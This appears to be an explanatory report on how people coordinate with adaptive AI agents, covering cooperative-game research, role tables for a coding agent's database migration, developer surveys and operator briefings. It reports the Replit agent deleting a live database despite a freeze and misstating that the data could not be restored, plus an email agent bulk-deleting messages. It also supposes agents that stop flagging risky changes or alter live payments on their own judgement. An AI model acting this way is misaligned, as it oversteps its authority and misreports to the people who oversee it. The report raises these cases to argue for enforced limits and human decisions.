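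Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, trained five existing kinds of adaptive agent with fixed partners and tested them in a version of *Overcooked* with several recipes. The agents succeeded in about 95% of episodes with fixed partners, but in only 35% to 56% with partners that also adapted to them.

### Why no agent can adapt to everyone

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that no learning method can guarantee that an agent will eventually learn to cooperate with every partner who is willing to cooperate.

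The proof uses a game in which Alice and Bob repeatedly choose among *N* actions, forever. They score 1 in each round if they choose the same action and 0 if they don't. Alice knows these rules but not Bob's strategy. Her regret is the long-run average score she would have earned by playing the best single action from the start, minus the long-run average she actually earns.

Alice can't explore safely if Bob stops cooperating for good the first time she tries the wrong action. Loftin and Oliehoek exclude such partners by assuming that Bob is "open-ended". This means that, whatever has happened so far, if Alice commits to one action permanently, her long-run average payoff will approach a value that depends only on that action. But the assumption doesn't limit how long this takes.

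Ordinary learners can take longer and longer to adapt when a partner changes behavior. Suppose Bob matches whatever Alice has done most often. After she has played one action 100 times, she must play a different action 101 times before he follows. If she tries the new action for only 50 rounds, she will conclude that it doesn't work.

The theorem covers every game of this kind with three or more actions. For any learning method Alice might use, there is an open-ended Bob against whom her regret is at least

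½ × ((*N* − 2)/*N* − δ)²,

where δ can be as small as one likes. With three actions this comes to about 0.06 points a round, with ten it is 0.32, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

The proof constructs a Bob to suit each kind of Alice. If Alice always settles on one action eventually, Bob's favourite is the action she is least likely to settle on. He plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on, he plays his favourite whenever she has just played it, and otherwise keeps playing at random. Alice has probably settled on another action, so she earns about 1/*N* a round and never discovers that Bob's favourite would have earned her 1.

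If Alice never stops switching actions, Bob uses his knowledge of her method to predict how long she will stay with her current one. He plays at random until just after that point, then starts matching her, but by then she has nearly always switched. She sees only random play, even though any action would have earned her a reward of 1 if she had stuck with it.

A third kind of Alice sometimes settles and sometimes keeps exploring. Let γ be the probability that she never settles when her partner plays at random. Her loss is at least (*N* − 2)/*N* − γ − δ with the first Bob and at least γ × ((*N* − 1)/*N* − δ) with the second. Increasing γ lowers the first bound but raises the second, so no value of γ avoids both losses. Balancing the two gives the bound in the theorem.

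This result concerns an unusual worst case, in which Bob has to know Alice's method in detail and, for the third kind of Alice, may need predictions that no computer could make. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable method could cope with every computable partner. The theorem is also about averages over infinite time, so it doesn't establish how well an agent can adapt to a typical developer in an afternoon. The theorem means that in practice a designer has to assume something about how people adapt. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest, for example, a hierarchy in which some partners don't adapt, others adapt to those, and others expect their partners to adapt to them.

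### How NestRL trains with partners that adapt

NestRL is a training method based on that hierarchy. Biswas and colleagues use a kitchen with a divider that neither cook can cross. The cooks have 40 time steps to make one of three salads, each of which needs one ingredient from each side. They can't talk, so each has to work out from the other's movements which salad they are making. Each pair plays five episodes in a row.

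Level 0 consists of three hand-written programs, each of which makes one particular salad and ignores its partner. A level 1 agent trains with all three without being told which one it is paired with, so it learns to identify its partner and then help. Biswas and colleagues trained ten level 1 agents for the next stage and another ten for testing.

The level 2 agent, which is eventually paired with people, trains with the first ten level 1 agents. These partners are frozen, meaning that training no longer changes their programs, but they still adapt during play because their programs include ways of responding to what a partner does. The level 2 agent therefore practises with partners that change their behaviour, but it can't develop private conventions with them because they won't learn new ones.

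The agents learned to wait or lead without being programmed to. In 85.5% of episodes, level 1 agents chose their salad after the level 0 program did, typically five steps later. Two agents that both wait can get stuck, and level 2 agents learned to avoid this by choosing first. They did so in 79.6% of episodes, and in 84% of those cases their partner's first ingredient belonged to the same salad. Agents trained only with fixed partners chose first in 23% to 46% of episodes.

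In a larger kitchen with six salads, each partner could make only two, and the level 2 agent had to discover which. It learned to test its partner by picking up an ingredient, which it could easily put back, and watching what the partner did while it held it. The partner picked up an ingredient of its own after a median of 12 steps if it could use the one the agent was holding, and 29 steps if it couldn't. The agent almost never put anything on the shared plate until the partner had handled an ingredient that the partner could use.

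Probing was less effective when the agent's first guess was wrong. In 61% of these cases, the agent switched to an ingredient its partner could use, but only 21% of those attempts produced a salad in time. Most of its success came from guessing right at the start, which it did 87% of the time, probably because it remembered the partner from earlier episodes.

Biswas and colleagues also trained pairs of agents in the usual way, with both partners learning at once. These agents succeeded in 100% of episodes with their training partners but only 18.75% with partners from other runs. Even agents that had settled on the same salad often failed together. For six types of agent trained with NestRL's method, the same switch to unfamiliar partners lowered the success rate by between 4.9 and 27.7 percentage points.

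Finally, 25 people played ten episodes each with NestRL and ten with PACE, the existing method that did best in the earlier tests. They completed 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). Their success rate rose over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but stayed roughly flat with PACE. They also rated NestRL as more adaptive, giving it 4.42 out of 7 and PACE 2.56.

The difference is large, but the study is small and doesn't isolate the cause. PACE had trained with fixed partners. When Biswas and colleagues gave PACE NestRL's adaptive partners in simulation, its success rate rose from 56% to 83%, about the same as NestRL's 82%. The participants had also warmed up with hand-written programs and were told that these might prefer different recipes. This may have taught them to follow their partner, which suits an agent that tends to lead.

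### What the NestRL theorem assumes

Biswas and colleagues support the method with a theorem, which states that nested training never produces a "signalling convention". They define this as a way of playing that relies on an arbitrary code and fails with every partner who plays any other successful way. The theorem has three assumptions:

- People design the level 0 programs by hand, and none of these programs uses such a code.
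- Each later agent gets the best possible average score with at least two partners from the level below, and a single strategy exists that would be ideal with every one of them.
- The partners stay frozen while the agent trains.

The argument goes up one level at a time. If some strategy is ideal with every partner, any strategy with the best average must be too. The level 1 agent therefore plays successfully with all the level 0 programs. An agent that relied on a private code could succeed only with a partner that shared it, and no level 0 program does. So the level 1 agent does not rely on a private code, and the same reasoning then applies to level 2.

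The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the assumptions and the definition. The second assumption is especially hard to satisfy. An agent that has to find out who its partner is usually loses a little time, and where time affects the score, it can't do as well with each partner as an agent that knew from the start. The learning process also has to find the best strategy, which training doesn't guarantee.

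The definition of a signalling convention is also narrow. It excludes habits that suit some partners but clash with others, so the theorem doesn't rule them out. For example, an agent that always chooses first works well with partners who wait, but two such agents could easily hold different ingredients until time runs out.

The first assumption makes the theorem hard to apply to a coding agent. A designer can inspect a program that fetches tomatoes, but nobody writes a language model's starting behaviour by hand, and Hayler and colleagues found that such models can invent their own codes when asked to coordinate. The measured drop from 100% to 18.75% is better evidence for training with frozen partners than the theorem is.

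### Working out who the partner is

An agent trained with many partners may settle on one way of playing that works tolerably with all of them instead of learning to tell them apart. Ni and colleagues demonstrate this with a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob guesses the number and then learns whether he was right. Each Alice has her own code, which Bob has 16 rounds to learn. When the researchers trained a single Bob with more and more Alices, he increasingly failed to adapt to the one he was playing with.

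Ni and colleagues address this problem by training several specialist agents. Their program groups practice partners by how well they play with one another, trains one agent for each group, and learns to predict what the members of each group will do next. When a new partner arrives, the program starts with a randomly chosen specialist, then switches to the one whose group best fits the partner's behavior so far. In *Overcooked*, this method matched or outperformed a single agent in six of seven kitchens, and its advantage in the hardest kitchen grew with the number of practice partners. The method was tested only with simulated partners.

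Other methods keep a single agent but give it a way to represent its partner. Biswas and colleagues compared several of these methods, training each agent first with the fixed level 0 programs and then with adaptive level 1 partners. The percentages are the agents' success rates with adaptive partners they had not encountered before.

| Method | How it learns about the partner | Trained with fixed partners | Trained with adaptive partners |
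|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Practises identifying which training partner it has, and earns a bonus for getting it right | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | Has a memory but no separate task of modelling the partner | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | Predicts what the partner sees and does, and forgets after each episode | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | Makes the same predictions but remembers earlier episodes | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | Summarises the previous episode | 44% | 68% |
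| NestRL's network | Summarises the interaction so far, guided only by the score | 63% | 82% |

The choice of training partners mattered more than the method of inference. With adaptive training partners, LIAMX went from last place to first, and the Generalist, which does not explicitly model its partner, came second. Memory across episodes seems to help when the training partners are adaptive. However, the test partners came from the same process as the adaptive training partners, so this comparison favours agents trained with them.

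Inference is harder when the partner is out of sight. Yang and colleagues let each player see only a small area around itself and trained an agent to estimate where its partner had gone and what it would do next. In one narrow, ring-shaped kitchen, the agent averaged 125.8 points with unfamiliar simulated partners, compared with 77.3 for the next best method. The estimates helped most with partners who spent the most time out of view. In a study with 66 people, the agent scored higher than GAMMA and another generative method, and they ranked it first most often.

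A capable language model isn't automatically good at adapting to unfamiliar partners. Biswas and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 a text description of the kitchen and a record of earlier episodes with the same partner. When its partner could follow any recipe, GPT-6.1 succeeded in 89% of episodes, compared with 82% for NestRL. When each partner could make only two of the six salads, GPT-6.1 succeeded in 33% and NestRL in 77%, though GPT-6.1 improved from 16% in the first episode to 46% in the fifth. Similarly, a language-model agent might work well with a new developer as long as the developer can go along with its plan, and less well when it has to discover what the developer can't do.

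### From fellow cooks to operators

Kitchen experiments are useful for comparing training methods because the people in them are strangers to the agents, and the same person can play with several agents in random order. In studies by different teams, agents that had practised with more varied or more adaptive partners usually worked better with people. This is a reason to ask an agent's maker which partners it practised with and whether those partners ever changed their approach.

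The experiments provide much less evidence about supervision, because the two cooks have equal authority and receive the same reward. All the salads are worth the same, so it usually doesn't matter who chooses, and an agent that leads is helpful. A coding agent that starts replacing the payments database and relies on the developer to go along has made a decision that belonged to the developer. Both agents would count as coordinating successfully by the standard used in the kitchen experiments.

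Operators also know things the agent doesn't, including what they want, whereas the cooks' goal is printed on the screen. Biswas and colleagues leave for future work cases where a person has private information about the task or the preferred outcome, which is the normal situation for an operator. An agent trained only on joint scores also has no particular reason to question its partner. If a hurried developer approves everything, the easiest way for the agent to adapt is to stop pointing out risky changes.

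In another respect, the kitchens make coordination harder than it needs to be, because the cooks can't speak. NestRL has to hold up an ingredient and watch a dozen steps for a reaction, whereas a coding agent can ask a question. Probing may still be useful when a question is hard to answer in the abstract, since a developer may not know which layout they prefer until they see a draft. But a developer's silence is harder to interpret, because they may be away from their computer, whereas a cook who doesn't react probably can't use the ingredient.

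The experiments are also brief, and mistakes in them have very minor consequences. Most involve a few minutes of play by volunteers or paid recruits, in one family of games. An agent that adapts by trial and error over five 40-second episodes has time to recover from four bad ones, but the encounter with the police officer at the closed road allows perhaps one attempt. If the car ignores the first wave, the officer will step forward and signal differently, so a simulated officer who only repeats the same gesture would prepare the car poorly.

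## Dividing roles and authority before work begins

In the kitchen experiments, each cook had to work out from the other's movements who would fetch what. An operator can settle much of this before a coding agent does anything, in three stages:

1. Break the task into steps.
2. For each step, record who can do it, who can help, who must know about it and who decides.
3. Choose which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which are barred, meaning that the agent has no means of taking them.

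A police officer at a closed road has no time to work out roles and authority with a self-driving car. The company that runs the car has to do this in advance, for example by deciding whether an officer's gesture overrides the planned route.

### Rating what each side can do

The first two stages build on interdependence analysis, the planning tool in Coactive Design, which Johnson and colleagues developed for robots and their operators. The designer draws up a table with a row for each step and lists the knowledge, skills and resources that the step requires. The columns set out alternative arrangements, such as the robot positioning its own hand with the operator's help, or the operator positioning it with the robot's help. The designer then uses colours to rate the robot and the operator.

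| Colour | Side doing the step | Side supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help if the step is to succeed |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

Any colour but green in the first column marks a weakness, and any colour but red in the second marks a possible remedy. Johnson and colleagues call a dependency "hard" if the work can't succeed without it, and "soft" if it is an opportunity to do the work better, as when one colleague warns another that it has started to rain.

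The ratings also help the designer work out what each side must be able to see, expect and change. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a robot that can avoid obstacles but can't always tell whether one is passable. For the operator to help, they have to see the obstacle, the robot has to ask before it drives on, and the answer has to change what the robot does. An earlier researcher met these requirements by sending a picture and a yes-or-no question to a handheld device.

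Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 contest in which 26 teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. For one task, picking up a hose, they first had the robot replay a recorded sequence of movements. This failed repeatedly because the robot couldn't check its own grasp and the operator couldn't check it during the replay. They then let the operator step through the sequence, and finally let the operator change, repeat or skip any step. In the contest, the operator still had to intervene in half of the 50 sequences. Eight sequences failed, and the team recovered each time.

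The team came first with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up scored 39. One contest isn't enough to separate the effect of the method from the skill of the people who invented it. The hose example is better evidence because it shows how automating a whole sequence can remove a check the work depended on.

### A worked example: migrating a database

The colours show capacity, not authority, and an agent may be able to do something it should not do. An operator therefore needs to add columns for who must know and who decides.

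Suppose the developer from the payments company wants a newly adopted coding agent to change how the database stores amounts. The database holds dollars with decimals, such as 19.99, and the developer wants whole cents, such as 1999, to avoid rounding errors. This means adding a new column, copying the amounts into it, switching the program to it and removing the old column. The developer knows that the finance team's monthly report reads the old column, but the report's code is stored elsewhere. Some old payments include fractions of a cent.

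| Step | Who can do it | Who can help | Who must know | Who decides | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List everything that uses the old column | Agent, but not reliably, because it can't see the finance report | Developer | Finance team | Developer | Search the code alone |
| Choose a rule for fractions of a cent | Finance team | Agent, by counting the affected payments | Developer | Head of finance | Count them alone, in a copy of the data |
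| Write the migration and a way to reverse it | Agent | Developer, by reviewing it | Database administrator | Developer | Edit a separate version of the code alone |
| Rehearse on a copy of the data | Agent | Developer, by comparing totals | Database administrator | Developer | Run it alone |
| Back up the live data and test the backup | Database administrator | Agent, by drafting a checklist | Developer | Database administrator | Barred from the live data and backups |
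| Copy the live amounts and switch the program over | Release system, using the reviewed code | Database administrator | Finance team | Developer | Request the release, which needs approval |
| Remove the old column | Database administrator | Agent, by searching for remaining uses | Finance team | Database administrator | Barred |

A sensible rule for the last column is to let the agent act alone where people can easily notice and undo a mistake. Requiring approval makes sense for actions that affect live work but that a person can judge beforehand. If a mistake would be hard to undo and someone else can do the step, the operator should bar the agent from it.

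With an unfamiliar agent, the ratings are partly guesses. The developer should rate an untested ability yellow, whatever the agent's maker claims, and revise the rating after the rehearsal. If the totals before and after the rehearsal differ by more than the rounding rule would cause, the agent's work isn't ready for the live data.

Each row also implies a requirement for the agent's behaviour. Before approving the release, for example, the developer needs to see the number of payments and their total value, and be able to send the work back with a correction. A single program that copied the amounts, switched over and removed the old column would repeat the mistake with the hose, because nobody could compare the totals before the old amounts disappeared.

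Approving commands one at a time doesn't solve this. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, points out that a record might list 47 approvals without showing what result they were leading to. People who approve many commands may also stop reading them. The developer should therefore agree on an end state as well: every payment has an amount in whole cents, the totals match under the rounding rule, and the finance report still runs.

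### How developers divide the work now

Developers already divide work in a broadly similar way. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) began with the 2025 writings of four experienced programmers who had adopted coding agents early. They then surveyed developers in August and September 2026 and kept 242 responses after removing incomplete and careless ones. Of the respondents, 171 used coding agents at least monthly and 69 did not.

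The survey listed 19 activities and asked who should do each, on a scale from the human alone to the agent alone. These are some of the agent users' answers:

| Activity | Mainly or only the human | About equally | Mainly or only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Designing safety boundaries and test environments | 69% | 17% | 14% |
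| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Splitting work into chunks that a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Carrying out mechanical clean-up and fixes | 8% | 14% | 78% |
| Building throwaway prototypes | 4% | 12% | 84% |

The four early adopters had treated splitting work into chunks as a human task, so the boundary between human and agent work appears to be moving. Among those who answered, however, 90% of users and 94% of non-users agreed that a developer should still be as accountable for an agent's defective code as if they had written it themselves.

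A role table should name the person who decides and state what they will check, because people who accept the same responsibility can check different things. All four early adopters accepted full responsibility, but one insisted on a thorough manual review before release, while another no longer read most of the code and relied on knowing how the system fitted together.

Ververs and colleagues also asked how respondents would like to work with an agent, and found three notions of collaboration in the 154 written answers:

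- Most respondents thought in terms of activities. They would work closely with the agent on some steps, such as understanding unfamiliar code, and hand over others whose results they could easily check.
- A few, in 14 of the answers, expressed personal preferences without an engineering reason. One saw software as a craft and liked being a developer, while another, after almost 30 years of coding, never wanted to write a line again.
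- Some had a holistic view, in which collaboration meant the whole development process, including the parts that the agent does alone.

Two colleagues can therefore agree to "collaborate with the agent" and mean different things, which Ververs and colleagues expect to cause conflict in teams. Naming the steps, as in the migration table, helps colleagues see such a disagreement before work starts.

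The percentages are only a rough guide. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn, and 63% of the respondents who gave a country worked in Germany, although respondents elsewhere answered similarly. The survey also asked developers which division they prefer, so it doesn't show which one produces better software.

### Instructions, context files and plans

The quickest way for an operator to tell an agent how roles are divided is in conversation, but the agent may not retain the instruction. Huang describes a researcher who asked an email agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting her messages in bulk.

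A more durable option is a context file, a text file of standing instructions, often called AGENTS.md, that the agent's software loads at the start of each session. More than 60,000 public code repositories contain one, and agent makers recommend them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help.

The researchers collected 138 programming tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written context files, and added 300 tasks from 11 popular projects that had none. Four combinations of agent and model attempted the tasks without a context file and with one the agent had generated. They also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' own files. An attempt succeeded if the code passed all the tests.

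Generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and by 2% on the others, though chance could easily explain both differences (p = 0.87 and p = 0.37). They raised the cost by 20% and 23%, respectively. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4%, which was also not significant (p = 0.21). They raised the cost too. With Claude Code, for example, the average cost per task rose from $1.15 to $1.30.

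The files did change how the agents worked. The agents used one software tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the cost. But the overviews in many of the files didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

This result is more encouraging for dividing roles than it first appears, because Gloaguen and colleagues measured whether the code worked, not whether the agent stayed within its role. A rule such as "ask before editing a test" is useful only if the agent follows it. They recommend including only requirements that the agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing whether each permanent rule helps enough to justify keeping it. It also discusses an analysis of 2,303 context files, which contained relatively little guidance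 on security.

The evidence on context files is mixed. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) lists other evaluations in which the files improved success, reduced running time or made no measurable difference to correctness. It also describes a study of projects with written policies on AI contributions, in which agents that were not reminded opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Writing a rule down may therefore not be enough, so an operator should check that the agent's software loads the file automatically.

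A plan that both sides edit also lets the operator see how the agent has understood the task. One of Ververs and colleagues' respondents first works with the agent towards a shared understanding of the problem and solution, then lets it build alone and reviews the result. In the migration, if the draft plan left out the finance report, the operator could see the gap while it was still easy to fix.

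Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an agent shouldn't have a single level of autonomy for a whole task. They want agents to identify the points where a choice or commitment arises, so the user can redirect the work there instead of accepting or rejecting a finished plan. A database migration plan could mark such points before the live copy and before the old column is removed. But a plan can go out of date as the work proceeds, and having one doesn't prevent the agent from departing from it.

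### Why an instruction is not a limit

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze, which barred changes to the live system, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it.

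Much of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data while working in development. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's company, the biggest problem was that the agent had direct access to the live database during development. The freeze was only an instruction, so it could make a deletion less likely, but nothing in the system would block one.

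Replit responded by automatically separating the development database from the live one. It also improved its tools for restoring data and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit, its agent now can't modify the live database. This is an enforced limit because it holds even if the agent forgets or misreads all its instructions.

An operator still has to check for ways around such a limit. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the live one, including deleted columns. If the agent in the migration example removed the old column in development too early, publishing would remove it from the live database too. The developer should therefore read the list of structural changes before publishing, because publishing is what approves them. A limit also fails if somebody has left the live database's password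 in a file that the agent can read.

Checking the agent's actions with software outside the model is a middle option between a written rule and a complete block. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that the ContextCov system turned the rules in context files into such checks and reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% with the same rules only in the prompt. The remaining failures would be tolerable for a rule about naming files but not for one about deleting payments.

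The operator needs both enforced limits on the few actions that could do serious damage, and instructions and review for matters of judgement. Database permissions can stop an agent from deleting a table, for example, but they can't ensure that it rounds a payment the way the finance team wants.

### Whether to call the agent a teammate

Johnson and colleagues are among those who defend the disputed word "teammate". They want robots to perform less like remote-controlled tools or isolated machines and more like teammates who depend on one another. In their account, people and machines support each other, so a machine can also detect something for the person or improve the person's plan. They suspect that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they handle soft dependencies, in which one teammate gives another help that isn't required.

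Critics of the idea emphasise control and responsibility. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, note that shared norms and accountability constrain human teammates in ways they don't constrain agents. An update can also change an agent's behaviour between sessions. Lou and colleagues warn that a person may lose effective oversight of an agent even while the two share an understanding of the situation. One early adopter in Ververs and colleagues' study objected to the word "agent" because he thought agency and responsibility should remain with people.

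Ververs and colleagues partly agree with each side. They write that "agents are tools" and call the notion of AI autonomy a dead end, but they recommend that developers and agents aim for "togetherness", a term from pair programming for how well each partner understands what the other knows and is trying to do.

The two positions lead to different entries in a role table. Those who regard the agent as a teammate should fill in the "who can help" column generously and give the agent a duty to report unexpected findings, even outside its assigned step. The critics' concerns apply to the "who decides" column, which should always name a person. Those concerns also imply that the operator should repeat the rehearsal after a major update and shouldn't widen the agent's permissions just because working with it has been pleasant.

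These entries are mostly compatible, but they conflict over initiative. Suppose the agent notices during the migration that the program has been charging some customers twice. A good human colleague might fix the fault at once and mention it afterwards. If the agent did the same, it would change live payments on its own judgement, and the developer would have to answer for the result. The operator can keep most of the benefit of initiative by requiring the agent to report such a fault immediately and propose a fix, but letting the developer decide whether to apply it.

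## Preparing the operator for an unfamiliar agent

Many ratings in a role table for a new agent are guesses. An operator can replace some of them before work starts by reading the maker's instructions, asking people who have used the agent, and trying it on copies of old work. This gives the operator a mental model of the agent, but the agent gets no information about the operator.

### A briefing in five parts

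The briefing should tell the operator, in this order, how to stop the agent, what it does by default, which signals it accepts, what it can do and where it fails. The order matters because the operator may need the first three within a minute of starting. A developer can learn over an afternoon that an agent is poor at one kind of fault, but needs to know how to stop it before it starts deleting records.

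Suppose a colleague of the payments developer tries a new coding agent on a copy of the code, using 100 old faults whose correct fixes the team already knows. The colleague's briefing might look like this:

| What to know | Example entry | Quick check before real work |
|---|---|---|
| How to stop it | The stop key blocks the next command but lets the current one finish. Changes already made stay in place. | Stop it partway through a harmless task |
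| What it does by default | After fixing the assigned fault, it looks for similar ones and fixes those too. | Assign a fault that has a near-duplicate nearby |
| Which signals it accepts | "Ready" means it is waiting for permission. It reads new messages only between commands. | Type an instruction while it is working |
| What it can do | It fixed 80 of the 100 old faults correctly. | Assign an old fault and compare the fixes |
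| Where it fails | It got 9 of 15 faults involving refunds wrong. | Assign one of those nine |

The last check is worth doing even though the developer already knows the likely result. The 2026 review *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* notes that people's trust can fall sharply when they see an AI make an error, but that obvious errors sometimes help them learn when to rely on it.

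### Learning an agent's errors by using it

Without a briefing, the developer would have to learn from the agent's mistakes where it fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people do this. The researchers hired 25 online workers for each version of a game in which the worker decides whether objects on an assembly line are defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer for each object. Accepting the recommendation earns the worker 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 if it is wrong, while pressing a "compute" button gives the correct answer but earns nothing. The researchers chose the rule for defects at random, so workers could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

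In the simplest versions, Marvin was wrong about one kind of object, such as small circles, and right about everything else. One worker learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then wrongly trusted it on small blue ones before realising that colour didn't matter. This worker made most of their wrong decisions in the first 45 rounds. Workers earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, and generally when the objects had more visible features.

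Workers found inconsistent errors even harder to learn. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of one kind of object and never on the rest, workers' choices still improved with experience. But when he failed on 85% of one kind and 15% of the rest, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to half. The best policy was still to accept Marvin's advice on the other objects, which earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent each, but the scattered errors made the pattern harder to see.

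Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, so people in general may learn more slowly than these results suggest. A coding agent's errors are probably of the scattered kind, and the developer may not hear about a bad fix for weeks. This is a good reason to have one person test the agent systematically and share the results.

People who know about a failure can also arrange the work to avoid it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately built failures into an AI that played a combat game. One version stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this could keep using the AI by drawing enemies out of that quarter with their own units. A developer could similarly split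 a task so that the agent never has to edit the refund code.

### Teaching people about errors in advance

Hussein Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a short course can replace this trial and error. In their first experiment, reported in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), 150 online workers, split into three equal groups, answered questions about short passages. They could hand any question to a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group first worked through nine examples. For each, they answered the question, saw the correct answer and the AI's, studied two related examples, and wrote down a rule about when to use the AI. Another group got no training but, unlike the first, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

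On 15 test questions, the taught group averaged 58.2 out of 100 for closeness to the correct answers, and the untaught group averaged 57.6. Only 25 of the 50 taught workers had written the right rules. Some wrote rules that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good only at questions about musicians. Those with the right rules averaged 62.8 and the rest 53.5, although more careful workers may have been better at both writing rules and answering questions. Even workers with the right rules often failed to follow them.

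Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore gave people the rules instead of asking people to work them out. The main task was to spot traffic lights in blurred road photographs. The researchers first recorded how 25 people did this with and without an AI. A program then searched for groups of photographs on which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words. New participants judged a photograph from each group, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then read the rule for that group. At the end, they repeated any lessons they had got wrong.

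The researchers also taught people when to rely on GPT-3.5, an early language model, for multiple-choice exam questions. In some conditions, the screen also recommended using or ignoring the AI on particular items. There were 50 people in each traffic-light condition, and these are the average accuracies on the two tasks:

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
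| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042) but made no difference on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons were of little help on the exam questions because GPT-3.5 was much better than people at answering them and often expressed uncertainty in its explanations.

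Everyone who used the AI, with or without lessons, first read a "Human-AI card" that listed the AI's inputs, training data, average accuracy and accuracy on particular kinds of photograph. For example, the AI was right on 90% of photographs with more than five traffic lights but only 62% of those with one to four. The 5.4 points are therefore what the lessons added to the card, and the experiment doesn't show how much the card itself helped. A briefing that only lists error rates resembles the card, so the developer should also try a few of the cases behind those rates.

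### Which errors to include

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed on exam questions. GPT-3.5 had failure patterns that people could have learned, but Mozannar and colleagues' program was poor at finding them. Accuracy was also a misleading measure of learning, because a person can correctly distrust the AI's answer without knowing the right one. When Stringham and colleagues instead measured how well people could predict the model's failures, teaching helped, even though it had not improved people's accuracy when working with the AI. Likewise, a warning about refunds will improve the payments program only if the developer can fix refund faults or knows someone who can.

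Stringham and colleagues use two numbers to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the AI's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right answers that fit it. They set a minimum error ratio of 0.5, which means at least one wrong answer in three, but suggest that a lower threshold may suit medicine and other high-stakes work. In the payments example, the agent got 20 of the 100 old faults wrong, and the colleague might consider three patterns:

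| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults involving refunds | 9 | 6 | 45% | 1.5 |
| Faults that span several files | 18 | 60 | 90% | 0.3 |
| Faults involving leap years | 2 | 1 | 10% | 2.0 |

The refund pattern is the most useful. A warning about faults that span several files would apply to 78 of the 100 faults, most of which the agent fixed correctly, and leap years come up too rarely to include in a short briefing. Even if the developer handles every refund fault, the agent would get 11 of the other 85 wrong, or about 13%, so its other fixes still need review.

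An operator who knows how an agent works still needs to know what errors it makes. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and Liao (2026) had 48 people write cover letters with an AI assistant that occasionally made ungrammatical suggestions. Participants who had read about how the assistant worked understood it better and found it more usable than those who had read about what it did, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Understanding the assistant may have made them trust it more and check it less. By contrast, *Beyond Predictions* (2025) found that people could better judge when to trust an AI if they knew its strengths and weaknesses or its confidence in each decision.

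### Working with a synthetic pilot

In the experiments described so far, the person mostly had to accept or reject the AI's work. In a team, the person must also know what information the agent needs and when to send it. Researchers studied this with crews of three flying a simulated drone on 40-minute missions to photograph targets. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target, the pilot and photographer agree on a height and speed, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good. They type their messages, and a late one can delay the whole crew.

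*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a program that took the pilot's role. It simulated human thinking with 2,400 rules, had a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and could understand misspelled messages. In 120 test runs with simple programs in the other two roles, it scored 889, while human pilots averaged 767.

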